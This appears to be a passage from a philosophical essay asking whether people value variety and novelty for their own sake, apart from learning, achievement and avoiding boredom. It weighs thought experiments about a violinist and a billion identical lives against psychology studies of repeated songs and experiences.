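Ageing may be another kind of natural experiment. Yudkowsky wonders whether people become more tolerant of repetition with age because they have less time left to use what they discover. If so, it would be worth asking old people whether they miss their earlier restlessness, although the change itself might affect their answers.

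A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposed changing in small steps, each approved by the person who takes it. This rules out sudden brainwashing, but approval of each step doesn't guarantee approval of the result. Suppose a man is willing to reduce his boredom by 5% at a time but would refuse to halve it. After fourteen steps he has less than half of it left, and after sixty he has less than 5%, though he would have refused either change at the start.

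### When learning is equal

The replay case is a poor test of whether people value variety for its own sake, because it removes learning and achievement too. Someone who hates the idea might be reacting to the loss of any of the three. Suppose instead that a violinist plays for the same friends every evening. She knows Bach's second partita thoroughly, along with nineteen other pieces she enjoys just as much, and has nothing more to learn or achieve by playing any of them. She can play the partita every evening for ten years or play all twenty pieces in turn, and she won't tire of either plan. If she still prefers the twenty pieces, she has some wish for variety that learning, achievement and avoiding boredom don't explain.

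The same test is harder to set up for novelty, because a new experience always teaches people at least what it is like. If that counts as learning, then novelty without learning is impossible. The third view has a similar problem separating variety from contact with reality. If knowing twenty pieces of music gives someone more contact with reality than knowing one, then valuing contact with reality still involves valuing variety.

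Most of us would probably choose the twenty pieces, but we may be failing to imagine never tiring of one. When Galak and colleagues put a minute between songs, people preferred nine plays of their favourite to a mixture. This suggests people want variety in music largely to avoid tiring of it, which favours Pearce and the third view. In Geana's experiment, people spent more time on numbers they could learn to predict than on random ones. This also favours the third view, because the random numbers were more varied.

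Other results suggest that variety has some value beyond relieving boredom or helping people learn or achieve things. In Ratner's experiments, people switched to songs they liked less although they didn't seem to have tired of their favourites, and they remembered the varied sequences more fondly. They might have switched out of habit, but the fonder memories fit a suggestion from one reader of *In Praise of Boredom* that we could value a week of eating fruit as a whole rather than valuing each piece separately. A week with strawberries on Tuesday, blueberries on Wednesday and bananas on Thursday can seem better than one with strawberries on all three days, even if nobody learns or achieves anything.

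Kent's example of a billion copies of Alice is a clearer case. Each Alice learns and achieves as much, and has as many friends, as each person would in a population of a billion different people. If the varied population still seems better, that can't be because any Alice is missing out. But this preference is for variety among lives, and it gives nobody a reason to seek novelty in their own life.

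How much people would give up for variety also matters. Yudkowsky thinks that losing boredom would destroy almost all the value of the future, but the violinist might prefer twenty pieces to one and still give up little to have them. O'Brien's participants gave up only a small part of their payment to avoid repeating the tour, presumably in part to learn about another city. But they were avoiding only one repeat, and someone facing a billion might give up much more.
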